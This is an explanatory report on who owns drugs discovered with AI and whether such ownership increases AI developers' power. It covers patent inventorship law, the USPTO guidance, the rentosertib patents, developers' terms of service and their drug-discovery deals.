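# Who owns AI-discovered drugs, and whether ownership makes AI developers more powerful

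## AI-discovered drugs, their owners and what counts as power

An AI-discovered drug is a medicine whose biological target or molecule came largely from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, regardless of who tested it afterwards. Chemists have used computers for decades to search for drugs, but software now does far more of the searching. A handful of companies build the strongest general-purpose AI models, and some of them have begun to search for drugs themselves.

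Suppose one company's AI proposes a molecule that, after years of testing, turns out to cure a fatal lung disease. The AI company might then set the price and decide which countries get the drug first and which factories may make it. Those decisions could also fall to a drug maker that bought the rights, or to a government that refuses to pay what the owner asks. The AI company already had power because it controlled a system capable of finding cures. If it also makes the decisions about this cure, does owning it make the company more powerful than it was?

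### How a drug gets made

Work on a drug starts with a target, a molecule in the body (usually a protein) that plays a part in a disease and that a drug might block or boost. Researchers then look for a compound that acts on the target, and alter the compound until it is potent, tolerably safe and practical to make. The version they choose for testing is called a candidate until a regulator approves it.

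AI does much of its work in these two steps. Insilico Medicine, a drug discovery company, used its own AI for both. Its software analysed tissue data from patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, and identified the protein TNIK as a target. It then generated and refined compounds to block TNIK, one of which became the candidate rentosertib. The review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* puts the whole discovery stage at about 18 months, compared with the usual four to five years. Heffernan's *AI is finding drugs faster* cites company figures that show a slightly smaller difference, with Insilico taking 12 to 18 months to arrive at a candidate, compared with two and a half to four years for traditional methods.

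AI has played a smaller part in some other drugs. Chinese regulators recently gave conditional approval to Mprosevir, a COVID-19 drug from Westlake University, its associated laboratory and a company, Westlake Pharmaceuticals. According to Global Times' *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*, the team used a chemical screening method to narrow a library of 49 billion compounds to just over 100. An AI model cut those to nine within days, and six performed well in the laboratory. The team then spent two years improving and testing the molecule it chose, with more help from AI.

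AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) notes that there is no agreed standard for how much AI must be involved before a drug counts as "AI-discovered". It lists no AI-discovered drug with full US approval as of October 2026, and names zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, as the closest. A US decision on zasocitinib is expected in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Nimbus Therapeutics discovered the drug using both physics simulation and machine learning, and its research president rejects the description "first AI-approved drug". Rentosertib is a clearer example of an AI-discovered drug, since AI supplied both the target and the molecule.

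After discovery come laboratory and animal tests, which answer basic questions about safety. In the United States a company must then apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it gives the candidate to any person. The application contains the animal and toxicity data, details of manufacture and the plans for the trials, and the agency has 30 days to let the trials start or put them on hold. The FDA, in *Step 3*, describes three phases of human trials:

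- Phase 1 takes several months and involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers. Researchers learn how much of the drug a body can tolerate and what the immediate side effects are.
- Phase 2 takes from several months to two years, with up to several hundred patients. It yields more safety data and early evidence on whether the drug works, though the groups are too small to prove it.
- Phase 3 takes one to four years and involves 300 to 3,000 patients. Its purpose is to establish whether the drug benefits the people it is meant for, and it can expose rarer side effects.

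Going by the FDA's figures for each phase, only six or seven of every 100 drug candidates that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. If a drug does, the company submits its data, and FDA reviewers approve or refuse it. After approval, somebody has to manufacture the drug to a consistent standard, distribute it and persuade insurers, hospitals or health ministries to pay for it. The regulator keeps monitoring it for harms.

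AI does much less in this long second half. *The future of AI regulation in drug development* (Lenarczyk, Minssen and colleagues, 2025) cites data in which molecule discovery accounts for 76% of AI uses, and areas such as the analysis of clinical outcomes for only 3%. It attributes part of the gap to uncertainty about what regulators will accept. The European Medicines Agency, for instance, applies light scrutiny to AI in early discovery, but it wants companies to freeze and document their models before using them in the trials that decide approval.

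Paperwork is an exception. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* cites Merck's report that it cut the work on a first draft of a regulatory document from 180 hours to 80, and Pfizer's report that it produces first drafts of trial reports 40% faster. The review *Computer-aided drug discovery* reports that AI has also begun to influence manufacturing and supply chains, but that AI-assisted candidates still needed extensive chemistry and laboratory testing to reach the clinic.

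Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the Swiss drug maker Novartis, estimates that AI could cut the time from finished drug candidate to approval from about twelve years to seven or eight. In remarks that appear in The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases*, he said that waiting for information and waiting on operations take up roughly 40% of the current time, and that AI could reduce both sharply. The rest depends on how long cells, animals and patients take to respond. His estimate is optimistic, because even removing the whole 40% would leave a little over seven years.

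Rentosertib fits the pattern. Its discovery took about 18 months, and it entered phase 1 in 2021. The first phase 3 patient took the drug in September 2026, in a trial of about 320 people at 47 centres in China. The main results are expected in October 2029, according to AIAIAI.FYI, about eight years after human testing began.

### What general-purpose models can now do

Until recently, designing a new protein required specialised biology software and people who knew how to run it. In November 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published evidence that its general-purpose models can do much of this work through reasoning and ordinary computer code (*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*).

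In the main laboratory experiment, researchers gave the model GPT-6.2 the structures of five medically important proteins, each marked at the spot where a new, much smaller protein should attach. GPT-6.2 wrote code that generated shapes for the small proteins. A specialised model then proposed the sequence of chemical building blocks for each shape, and other specialised models helped choose which designs to make. OpenAI's research partner Onava tested 322 of them. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35, or about 11%, attached to their targets. Of those 35, 18 were for a single target, the immune protein IL-17A, and only one was for TrkA. In a separate test, GPT-6.2 redesigned the gripping loops of six small antibodies that attach to another immune protein, and 128 of 182 redesigns showed binding.

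OpenAI acknowledges that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had higher hit rates, although the rates depend on how strictly researchers filter designs before testing and what they count as binding. Joy Jiao, OpenAI's head of life sciences research, also said that key stages still need specialised systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. Models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic have shown similar results. Earlier that month, Xinming Tu, a researcher at the company Phylo, found that the latest Claude models beat specialised models at predicting the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins.

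A protein that attaches to its target in a laboratory still has to go through every animal and human test. Who has the design tool matters more to the question of ownership. A company that built its model for general use now also has a capable drug-design system, which it can apply to a new biological task by changing the written instructions.

### Who takes part

Developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build and control leading general-purpose models. They have mostly earned money by selling access to those models. In *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*, Ellis-Taitt (2026) describes how they are moving beyond that business, and warns that smaller specialist firms have little time to prove they offer something the developers cannot build or buy. Anthropic has already paid $400 million for Coefficient Bio, a drug discovery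 start-up of about ten people, and launched its own early-stage programmes for neglected diseases that the drug industry considers unprofitable.

AI drug companies use their own or rented AI to find drugs. They include Insilico and Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind and raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. GEN's *Pharma Races to Scale AI as Billions Flow into Drug Discovery* also covers Xaira Therapeutics, which started in 2024 with more than $1 billion, and Chai Discovery, which licenses an antibody-design model to Pfizer.

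Pharmaceutical companies such as Novartis, Pfizer, Eli Lilly and Takeda run large trials, deal with regulators and sell medicines around the world. Many of them now also supply decades of unpublished experimental data, which AI companies want. Under Pfizer's agreement with Chai, for example, Chai trains a custom model on Pfizer's data.

Universities carry out much of the research that identifies targets, and sometimes take a drug all the way to market, as Westlake did. Governments fund research, grant patents, approve medicines and, in many countries, pay for them. Private insurers and hospitals are the other big buyers. Patients have the most at stake but seldom take part in negotiations.

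### Patents and trade secrets

A patent is a right to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention. Each country grants its own, and the right usually lasts 20 years from filing. In exchange, the applicant must publish a description good enough for a skilled person to reproduce the invention, so anyone can read how to make a patented drug and may make it once the patent expires. The patent owner still needs a regulator's permission to sell the drug, and the 20 years usually keep running during the trials. *AI Meets The Lab* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Jones Day, estimates that expiring patents put more than $200 billion in sales of branded medicines at risk by the end of the decade. Patent offices in the major jurisdictions also require a human inventor, which complicates patenting a molecule that an AI proposed.

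Unlike a patent holder, the owner of a trade secret does not publish the information. The law protects valuable information for as long as its owner takes reasonable care to keep it confidential, which may be forever. But it protects only against theft, leaks and other improper ways of getting the information. A rival may legally work out the same information independently or by taking a product apart.

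Patents suit drug molecules because any competent laboratory can analyse a pill bought from a pharmacy. Companies can more easily keep an AI model's internal settings, the data behind it and the records of thousands of failed compounds secret, because they can use all of these without handing them over. Most drug projects rely on both patents and secrecy. The company keeps the compound confidential at first and files for a patent before publishing anything about it. If a drug maker uses an AI developer's system in those early months, its unpublished structures and ideas about targets may sit on computers that also serve its competitors. Jones Day advises companies to settle in the contract how the provider will keep one client's data from benefiting another.

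### What a company can control

A company working on AI-discovered drugs may control the AI that makes discoveries, meaning the model, the computers it runs on and the people who know how to improve it. It may control the discoveries themselves, through patents, secret data or a contract that gives it a share of sales. Or it may control the means of bringing a drug to patients: laboratories, trial sites, regulatory approvals, factories, sales staff and enough money to wait ten years.

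The company that discovers a drug with AI is often not the one that holds the rights to sell it. Relay Therapeutics discovered lirafugratinib, a drug for a form of bile duct cancer, on a platform that combines machine learning with laboratory work. The FDA (2026) approved the drug on September 23, and another company, Elevar Therapeutics (2026), sells it under an exclusive worldwide licence from Relay. Zasocitinib came from Nimbus but now belongs to the Japanese drug maker Takeda, which ran its final trials.

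AI developers' main strength is the AI itself. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also has a stake in discoveries through Isomorphic, but Isomorphic works with Novartis, Eli Lilly and Johnson & Johnson, which have the trial and sales operations. Anthropic's own programmes concentrate on work before human trials. A drug maker that simply pays for access to a model may keep every molecule it finds, in which case the developer owns none of the results.

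### Kinds of power

Power is the ability to get one's way even when others object. A company can have power in a market, in a negotiation or in politics, and a drug patent does not necessarily give it all three.

Market power is the ability to charge well above cost without losing too many buyers. A patent gives its owner a lot of market power if the drug is the only cure for a fatal lung disease, but very little if it is the sixth pill for high blood pressure, because doctors can prescribe one of the other five.

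Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms from another party. It depends heavily on each side's outside option, which is what it can still obtain if the talks fail. A health ministry with dying patients and no alternative treatment has a poor outside option, so the owner of the cure can demand better terms. An AI provider can have bargaining power without owning a patent. A small biotechnology firm that has built all its research around one provider's AI may accept a price rise because leaving would be too difficult, even if the firm owns every molecule it has found.

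Political power is influence over what governments do, including the laws they pass, the taxes they levy, the contracts they sign and the rules they choose to enforce. Companies get it through money, expertise and public goodwill, and by supplying things a government would struggle to replace.

Developers already earn fees from AI models that few others can match, and those models also bring them dependent customers and close government interest. Comparing two hypothetical developers with equally good models shows what owning drugs adds. One rents its model to drug makers and owns no medicines, while the other uses its model to find the lung cure and keeps the patent. Both collect fees and have access to ministers. The power that comes from owning the cure is only what the patent holder can obtain that the other developer cannot. If a government would have offered both the same tax treatment,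 for example, the patent made no difference to that decision, however much it earned in sales.

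## Whom the law treats as the owner of an AI-made discovery

A drug company usually comes to own a new molecule in three steps. One of its scientists conceives the molecule and is therefore the inventor. The inventor's rights pass to the company under an employment contract, or to a partner under a research agreement. The company then applies for a patent, and an examiner checks that the molecule is new and useful, that a skilled chemist would not have found it obvious, and that the application explains how to make it.

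AI makes the first step uncertain, because if a model produced the molecule and no person conceived it, nobody has an inventor's rights for the contract to transfer.

Getting the inventors wrong can ruin a patent, partly because any co-owner of a US patent may license it without the others' consent. In *Ethicon v. U.S. Surgical* (1998), Ethicon sued a rival over a surgical instrument. The rival found a technician who had worked on the instrument but was not named on the patent, and obtained a licence from him. The court recognised him as a co-inventor and dismissed the suit.

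### What it means to conceive a molecule

US courts define conception as forming in the mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The inventor needs a particular solution, clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research. A general goal or a research plan is not enough.

An inventor does not have to know that the invention will work. Scientists at the drug maker Burroughs Wellcome thought of treating HIV with the compound AZT, and researchers at the US National Institutes of Health later confirmed that AZT acted against the virus. In 1994 the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, held that the government researchers were not co-inventors because the company's idea was already complete.

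To be the inventor of a new molecule, a person's idea has to include its structure. Jorge Goldstein and David Holman, two patent lawyers writing in the law review IDEA (2026), compare two disputes over who invented a compound. In *MacMillan v. Moffett* (1970), MacMillan screened compounds and was the first to confirm that one was active, but lost because Moffett had already thought of its structure. In *Bergendahl v. Sasai* (2016), nobody had thought of the active compound beforehand, so the researcher who picked out its structure from several others was the inventor.

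Both disputes were between people. Stephen Thaler, a physicist and computer scientist who built an AI system called DABUS, brought the first big case about a machine. In July 2019 he applied for US patents on a flashing emergency light and a food container with a fractal surface. He named DABUS as the only inventor and said that naming himself would be false because he had contributed nothing to the conception.

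The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) refused the applications, and the Federal Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being, and the judges found nothing in the Act to suggest that Congress meant anything else. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

The judges said in their ruling that they were not deciding whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help. Thaler had denied playing any part in the inventing, whereas drug companies always name scientists who say they contributed.

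### The US guidance of 2024 and its replacement

The patent office tried to fill that gap in February 2024 with guidance that borrowed the *Pannu* factors, the test courts use when several people say they invented something together. Each person must contribute significantly to the invention, the contribution must not be trivial compared with the whole invention, and the person must do more than explain what the field already knows. USPTO (2024) applied this test even to one person working alone with an AI, and that person had to pass it for every claim in the patent. Claims are the numbered statements that define what the owner can stop others from doing.

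The office added some principles for applying the test:

- Giving an AI a problem was not enough to make someone an inventor, though skilled prompting aimed at a particular solution might be.
- Recognising that an AI's output was valuable was not necessarily enough. Changing the output significantly could be, and so in some situations could a successful experiment with it.
- A person who built or trained an AI to solve a specific problem could be an inventor of what it produced.
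- Owning or overseeing the AI did not make anyone an inventor.

On 28 November 2025 the USPTO withdrew all of its earlier guidance on AI-assisted inventions. Under its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the *Pannu* factors apply only to deciding whether two or more people are joint inventors. The guidance treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or a research database, even when they generate ideas. Examiners ask only whether a person conceived the invention in the traditional sense, and they normally presume that the application names the right people. The office also does not let applicants rely on the earlier filing date of a foreign application that names an AI as its sole inventor.

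Rich and Borella (2025) attribute the change to a new administration, since both versions of the guidance rest on the same court decisions. Examiners are now encouraged to be more flexible and grant more patents. But the guidance does not bind courts, so a company may find it easier to get a patent than to defend it.

A court would have to decide whether a chemist can conceive a molecule by reading its structure off a screen. A chemist who has read the structure knows it completely and can describe it, and if the AI is only a tool, nobody else conceived it first. *Bergendahl* gives some support to treating the chemist as the inventor, because the inventor in that case was the person who identified the right structure among several.

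Goldstein and Holman think that calling AI a tool evades the problem. A human colleague who supplied the structure would probably be a co-inventor, so the chemist's conception may be incomplete when an AI supplies it. The patent would then name the wrong inventors, and the owner could not correct it because an AI cannot be named as an inventor. In *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties* (2026), the Federal Circuit held a patent invalid because the owner could not find a missing co-inventor to add.

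Nobody yet knows which view the courts will take. Challengers in the United States have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that a patent is invalid, which is hard when most of the evidence is in the owner's laboratory records. Few are likely to try unless the drug makes a lot of money, so patents on the most valuable AI-discovered drugs are the most likely to be challenged.

### Germany, Switzerland and South Africa

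Thaler filed in many countries, and most refused. R&D World lists rejections in Britain, Canada, South Korea, Taiwan and New Zealand, and at the European Patent Office. An Australian court accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, reasoning that an inventor could be a person or a thing, but the review *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* says the decision lasted only until 2022.

As a compromise, Germany's Federal Patent Court accepted an application that named Thaler as the inventor and added that he "prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to create the invention". Thaler objects to this wording because, he says, DABUS does not work by prompting. In June 2025, Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court also required a human inventor. It indicated that a person could qualify by providing training data, influencing how the AI processed it and recognising that the result was patentable.

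Neither court accepted a machine as an inventor, but both seem willing to accept a smaller human contribution than US law may require. In the United States, Thaler maintained that he had conceived nothing, and a US applicant who admitted that would get no patent. A company could therefore hold a valid German patent on an AI-made molecule but no valid US one.

South Africa did grant a patent naming DABUS as the inventor. Its patent office registers patents without examining whether the invention deserves one, so the grant is weak evidence that South African judges would accept a machine inventor.

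### Who invented rentosertib?

Insilico's lung drug, rentosertib, is a good test case because the company has published so much about how the drug was found. When Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the phase 3 trial in July, it said that its Pharma.AI platform had discovered and designed the drug, but the patents list only people as inventors.

Two US patents relate to the drug rentosertib. *Kinase inhibitors* (2023), which Insilico applied for in February 2020, covers a family of compounds that includes rentosertib. The other covers ways of using such compounds to block the drug's target, TNIK. Insilico's application on methods, *Methods of Inhibiting Kinases* (2020), lists Aliper, Aladinskiy and Zavoronkovs as the inventors and an Insilico company as the applicant.

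The law firm Steptoe has compared the patents with the scientific paper on the discovery. Insilico's target-finding software ranked TNIK first among proteins of its type. The scientists chose the pocket on TNIK where the compound should attach, set up the company's chemistry software to design small molecules for that pocket, and added a chemical requirement that narrowed the results. The software ran 30 generative models in parallel to propose compounds, and rentosertib had the best properties of the compounds it returned.

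Joanna Wang, Insilico's general counsel, describes a larger role for the scientists in *Navigating the USPTO's AI inventorship guidance in AI-driven drug discovery* (2025). She writes that the software produced a varied set of candidates, and that choosing which to make and test took significant human expertise. Insilico logs its staff's decisions so it can show what each named inventor contributed.

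A challenger could argue that the scientists described what they wanted and the software supplied the molecule. Insilico could reply that the scientists had narrowed the problem a great deal before the software started, and that they chose the molecule afterwards. Insilico seems to have the better case under the 2025 guidance. A court might be less generous, particularly if it treats the software's work as conception, because choosing the best of several finished structures would then look more like testing than inventing. Steptoe takes no position on whether the patents are valid.

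Insilico avoids a dispute over who should own the drug because it both built the software and runs the drug programme. It benefits whether the credit goes to its chemists or its engineers.

### When another company built the AI

Suppose instead that a drug maker's chemist uses a model rented from OpenAI to find a molecule. The chemist may be an inventor, but OpenAI's engineers almost certainly are not, because they trained the model for general use and may never have heard of the disease the molecule is meant to treat.

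The 2024 guidance illustrated this distinction with hypothetical examples. As Wang describes them, an engineer who trained and maintained a general drug-prediction model was not an inventor of the resulting compound, but an engineer who built a new model to fix a specific fault in earlier compounds was an inventor. Examiners no longer use these examples as guidance, but the ordinary rules on joint inventors still apply between the engineer and the chemist, and they support the same distinction.

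A developer therefore doesn't own a drug just because its model found it. It can gain ownership by employing the inventors or by negotiating a share in a contract. Wang reports that when AI drug companies work for pharmaceutical clients, the client typically owns all the results and the AI company rarely asks for any of them. Clients insist on full ownership because buyers and licensees want a drug with no competing claims on it.

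### Three ways of working with a model

A chemist picks a target, sets limits on the molecule's size and toxicity, and asks an AI model for designs. She rejects most of them, changes the limits, runs the model again and alters the best result by hand. Her employer can probably patent the final molecule. It can also patent her method of making it, if that is new. Her alteration is the strongest evidence of conception, because the model did not give her the final structure. If she used the model's last suggestion unchanged, her employer has to rely on the choices she made along the way. Marty Gomez, a patent lawyer at Goodwin, says in an interview on Mondaq that whether the human is an inventor depends on the nature of the interaction.

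Suppose a chemist only types "find a drug for this disease" and sends the answer to a laboratory. Goldstein and Holman compare this with *Ex parte Smernoff* (1982), in which the patent office's appeal board held that a person who merely proposes a problem is not necessarily an inventor. The patent would be in serious doubt. The patent office might still grant it, because the examiner would see a human named as the inventor and have little reason to question that.

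Real projects usually involve more human work than this. In 2025, researchers used generative models to design antibiotics without starting from any chemical fragments. The models produced nearly 30 million structures, and the team made and tested 22. One, DN1, was potent against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. The researchers had set the problem and the criteria but did not know DN1's structure until the software generated it. Goldstein and Holman use DN1 to show how hard such cases are, but do not say who they think invented it.

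Even without a valid patent on the molecule, the company could patent a better dose, a stable tablet or a manufacturing method if its scientists worked one out. The FDA also limits copies of new drugs, regardless of who invented the molecule. For five years after approving a new small-molecule drug, it stops makers of copies from relying on the company's trial data. It does not approve copies of a new biological drug for twelve years.

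If an AI agent working alone chooses the disease, designs a molecule, orders the experiments and reports the result, there is no inventor under current US law, so no one can hold a valid patent on the molecule. The company using the agent can keep the result secret, but only until it sells the drug. It could also have its scientists improve the molecule and patent the improvement, but anyone could still use the original.

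No drug has come about in quite this way, but some laboratory work is getting close. Ginkgo Bioworks and OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston, where it designed and ran more than 36,000 protein-production experiments over six months and cut costs by 40% compared with the previous benchmark. According to R&D World, people improved the ingredients and decided when the model could read a relevant paper. GPT-5 had proposed the most important ingredient change before it could read that paper, but nobody applied for a patent.

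It is also uncertain whether anyone would find out that an AI made the discovery. A company has an obvious reason to name as inventor a scientist who watched the agent work. That scientist would have to sign a declaration that they are an original inventor, and deliberately lying on it is a crime. But the law is so unsettled that someone who read the agent's report and saw its importance might sign honestly.

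### Which kinds of discovery anyone can own

Drugs are unusually easy to own because a patent on a new molecule, which patent law calls a composition of matter, covers the molecule however a competitor makes it and whatever the competitor uses it for. In the United States, a molecule that already exists in nature does not qualify for such a patent. A new medical use for a known molecule can be patented, as with AZT, but the patent covers only that use.

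AI is good at finding new uses for existing drugs. In one case that Goldstein and Holman describe, an AI system searched all FDA-approved drugs for treatments for a rare immune disorder and ranked adalimumab, an arthritis drug, first. A patient who had not responded to other treatment took it and went into long-term remission. Human researchers had separately identified the biological pathway that adalimumab blocks, so it is as hard to decide who conceived the treatment as it is for a new molecule.

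The rules for molecules also apply to new materials, such as battery electrolytes and alloys. Makers of materials can often benefit more from secrecy, though, because a competitor may work out what a material contains without learning how to make it.

Algorithms are harder to patent. US courts treat a mathematical method as an abstract idea that nobody can own, though a company may be able to patent a specific technical process that uses one. Wang adds that AI algorithms change so fast that patents suit them poorly, which gives developers another reason to keep their models secret.

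Nobody can patent a mathematical proof or the theorem it establishes. Copyright protects the wording of a proof but not its reasoning, and in the United States it does not protect text that an AI wrote without a human author. When GPT-5.2 Pro helped disprove a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős in January 2026, anyone could use the result immediately. A developer whose AI proves theorems may gain a lot of prestige, but it cannot charge people for using the theorems.

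### Could a few companies patent millions of molecules?

A company with a strong model and a large legal budget might try to patent every promising molecule for a target, then demand payment from whoever turned one of them into a medicine. The USPTO raised a similar concern in 2024, when it said it did not want patents "locking up innovation created without human ingenuity". King (2026) warns more broadly in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that machines able to automate research could concentrate scientific power.

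Drug companies already claim far more molecules in patents than they make. The *Kinase inhibitors* patent describes a skeleton of linked rings with many interchangeable parts at each position, allowing an enormous number of possible compounds. AI would let a company make similarly broad claims for many more targets.

The first of several obstacles is disclosure. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), Amgen had claimed every antibody that attached to a particular part of a cholesterol-related protein and blocked it. Its patents gave the sequences of 26 antibodies, but the claims could have covered millions. The US Supreme Court held the claims invalid because anyone who wanted the rest would have had to find them by trial and error. A company that lists a million structures generated by a model has a similar problem if it cannot show other chemists how to make them. This obstacle may shrink as AI improves,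 since an applicant could argue that any chemist with a good model can make all the claimed molecules.

An applicant also needs a use for each invention, and a model's prediction that a molecule might do something may not be enough. A company that patents molecules in bulk before testing them uses up years of protection it will want later. Rentosertib's compound patent would normally expire in February 2040, only about ten years after the main phase 3 results are due.

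Competitors can block patents on molecules by publishing them first. An examiner compares each claim with everything already public, so a university or a rival could run its own model and post the molecules online. In the United States, the earlier document must enable a skilled chemist to make the molecule, which a bare list of millions of structures might not do, but it doesn't have to show that the molecule works as a drug. Someone else could still patent a medical use, as happened with AZT. Publishing first might also harm patients, because companies might refuse to pay for trials of a molecule they could not own, even if it would make a good drug.

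AI may also make more discoveries too obvious to patent. Examiners ask what would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. If ordinary chemists routinely use AI, and a widely available model gives the same molecule to anyone who asks about the target, a patent on that molecule becomes hard to justify. US law does not let an examiner refuse a patent simply because the inventor found the answer easily, so the examiner has to argue that others would have found it too.

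Patent law's requirement that an invention not be obvious favours companies that keep their best models to themselves. A molecule that only an unreleased model can find would not be obvious to chemists without access to it. A developer could use its strongest model for its own drug programmes, patent the results and then release the model.

Even then, publication would help its competitors. Quinn's *AI and Drug Patents* (2026) describes "super-fast followers", companies that can analyse a newly published invention and quickly file patents on related candidates. Quinn's *The Patent Disclosure Trap* (2026) warns that AI could weaken the financial incentive for drug discovery. If a rival can use a model to study a patent and design a different molecule for the same target within weeks, the original patent is worth less.

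Patenting millions of untested molecules therefore looks like a poor strategy under current law. A developer would do better to pick a few hundred targets, test some molecules for each, and claim a small family of related molecules around each one that works. This could still give one company the rights to many drugs.

### Proposals to change what companies can patent

Goldstein and Holman want to make patents on AI-made inventions easier to get and safer to hold. They propose that Congress replace the word "individual" in the definition of an inventor with "inventive entity", which could include an AI. Applicants would no longer have to name inventors or supply their sworn declarations, and whoever owned the invention could apply directly.

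Their main reason is that companies will otherwise have to either patent AI-made molecules and risk losing the patents in court, or keep more of their research secret, which slows down everyone else. Investors may also refuse to fund drugs with doubtful patents, and research may move to countries with friendlier rules.

The proposal would make it harder to decide who owns a discovery. At present, ownership starts with a human inventor and passes to the next owner under the inventor's contract. Without a human inventor, a court might have to choose between the company that used the AI, the developer that built it and the supplier of the data. Developers would have a strong incentive to settle the question in advance through their terms of service, and small customers might have little choice but to agree.

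Before the 2024 guidance was replaced, Wang suggested a different way of widening patents. She wanted the patent office to consider recognising people who improve general AI capabilities, even if they were not working on a particular disease. That would reward the people whose work made the discovery possible. It could also give a developer's engineers a claim to drugs that its customers found, which would matter more for developers' power than most changes to patent law. Wang warned that disputes over such claims could delay drug development.

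Others would deny patents on inventions that no human conceived. One reason comes from a 2023 copyright case that Thaler also brought, in which a US court said that machines do not need the incentive of exclusive rights. If an AI can find a molecule for a few dollars, the public gains little by granting a monopoly on it. Denying patents would also stop companies from monopolizing large areas of chemistry.

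Companies rely on drug patents to recover the cost of trials as well as discovery. If a ban on patenting AI-made discoveries let competitors copy a drug as soon as it succeeded, a company would not risk money on trials unless data exclusivity or public funding made up for the missing patent. A ban would also be difficult to enforce, since companies could exaggerate what their scientists did.

A shorter patent is a possible compromise. AI reduces the time and cost of discovery, so the owner might need fewer years of exclusive sales to recover its investment. But most of the saving comes before human trials, and a uniform cut would do the most harm to drugs that take longest to test. World Trade Organization rules also require members to offer patents lasting at least 20 years from filing. A country that wanted a shorter term for AI-made drugs would probably have to refuse them ordinary patents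 and create a separate right, perhaps one that began when the regulator approved the drug.

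## How AI developers acquire a stake in drugs

An AI developer's engineers rarely count as inventors of the drugs its customers find, so a developer that wants a stake in drugs has to negotiate one or find drugs itself. Most developers sell access to their models and leave the discoveries to the customer. They could also ask for a share of a drug's sales, buy or build a drug business, or keep their best model to themselves and use it to find drugs that nobody else can.

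### Selling access

Drug makers mostly pay for a developer's model by subscription or by usage, as they do for other software. The developer gets its fee whether or not the research succeeds, and the drug maker applies for any patent.

Under OpenAI's standard business agreement, the customer owns everything the model produces in response to the customer's requests, and OpenAI transfers any rights it might have had. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, found the same clause in force in August 2026. OpenAI gives individual users the same right. Anthropic's commercial terms, dated June 2025 and still current in October 2026 according to ConductAtlas, are very similar, but Anthropic transfers its rights only if the customer has complied with the rest of the terms. Google has also disclaimed ownership of new intellectual property in its models' output in its cloud terms.

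Owning the output gives a drug maker much weaker protection than owning a patent. The AI developer agrees not to claim the molecule, but anyone else still can. OpenAI warns that other users may receive similar output, which then belongs to them. Two drug makers working on the same target could therefore each own a copy of the same chemical structure, and the one that filed first would normally get the patent.

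OpenAI also promises to cover its business customers if somebody claims that an output infringes a patent or copyright. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), that promise lapses if the customer has modified the output. Chemists who strengthen their patent by altering an output may therefore lose OpenAI's protection.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains its models on business customers' data by default. OpenAI may do so if the customer explicitly agrees, and ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes a term in Anthropic's contract that bans it outright. A drug maker's failed experiments therefore shouldn't make the developer's next model better at finding drugs, unless they sign a separate deal.

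Specialised AI drug companies often do sign such deals. Lawyers writing on Mondaq describe contracts in which the AI company runs the analysis itself and may train its model on the client's data. They warn that this training is hard to undo, since deleting the data does not remove what the model has learned from it. They also say the two sides disagree over "unblocking" licences. A client that receives a molecule wants a guarantee that using it will not infringe the AI company's intellectual property, while the AI company wants to keep that guarantee narrow.

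OpenAI and Anthropic both sell products made for drug research. OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model specialised for biology, chemistry and drug discovery, in April 2026, and now uses the name Rosalind for a set of life sciences tools. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* that OpenAI was adding software that lets drug companies have AI agents do jobs such as monitoring studies and spotting delays. OpenAI bought the software to sell to drug makers, and did not announce that the acquisition included any drugs.

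Anthropic's Claude Science, launched in June 2026, is a workbench, not a drug-design model. A scientist can give it one instruction, such as to screen for a promising compound, and Claude searches databases, runs specialised programs and returns the results. In pharmaphorum's *The Claude effect*, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, calls it a "front door" to existing tools. Anthropic has let researchers use it free or at a discount.

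Large drug makers have adopted these products quickly. The chief executive of Bristol Myers Squibb, which uses Claude, said at an Anthropic event that the company uses AI to screen all of its small-molecule candidates before they reach a laboratory (MedCity News, 2026). Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, signed a partnership with OpenAI in April and later chose Claude Science too, as Jensen (2026) reported in *Novo looks to Anthropic's AI models to 'supercharge' drug development*.

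Some customers get help from an AI developer's scientists as well as its software. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's scientists have worked closely with six organisations that develop medicines. One of them, Divergence Labs, is seeking a new treatment for food allergies. NDTV's *A One-Person Startup Just Got Bought By Anthropic* reports that Claude produced about 35,000 antibody designs for it in roughly a month, and that early tests found a handful of promising ones.

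Partnerships like this could complicate ownership. An Anthropic scientist who helps design a particular antibody might be a joint inventor, unlike an engineer who trained the model for general use. The standard terms cover only what the model produces, so the partners would need a separate agreement about what the scientist contributes.

### Taking a share of sales

Sally Epstein, an entrepreneur in residence at the investment firm Cambridge Innovation Capital, argues that software fees are limited because customers will not pay more for AI to do people's work than they would pay the people. A new drug has no such limit, because nobody could buy it before. She thinks developers need markets without this limit to justify what investors have paid for their shares.

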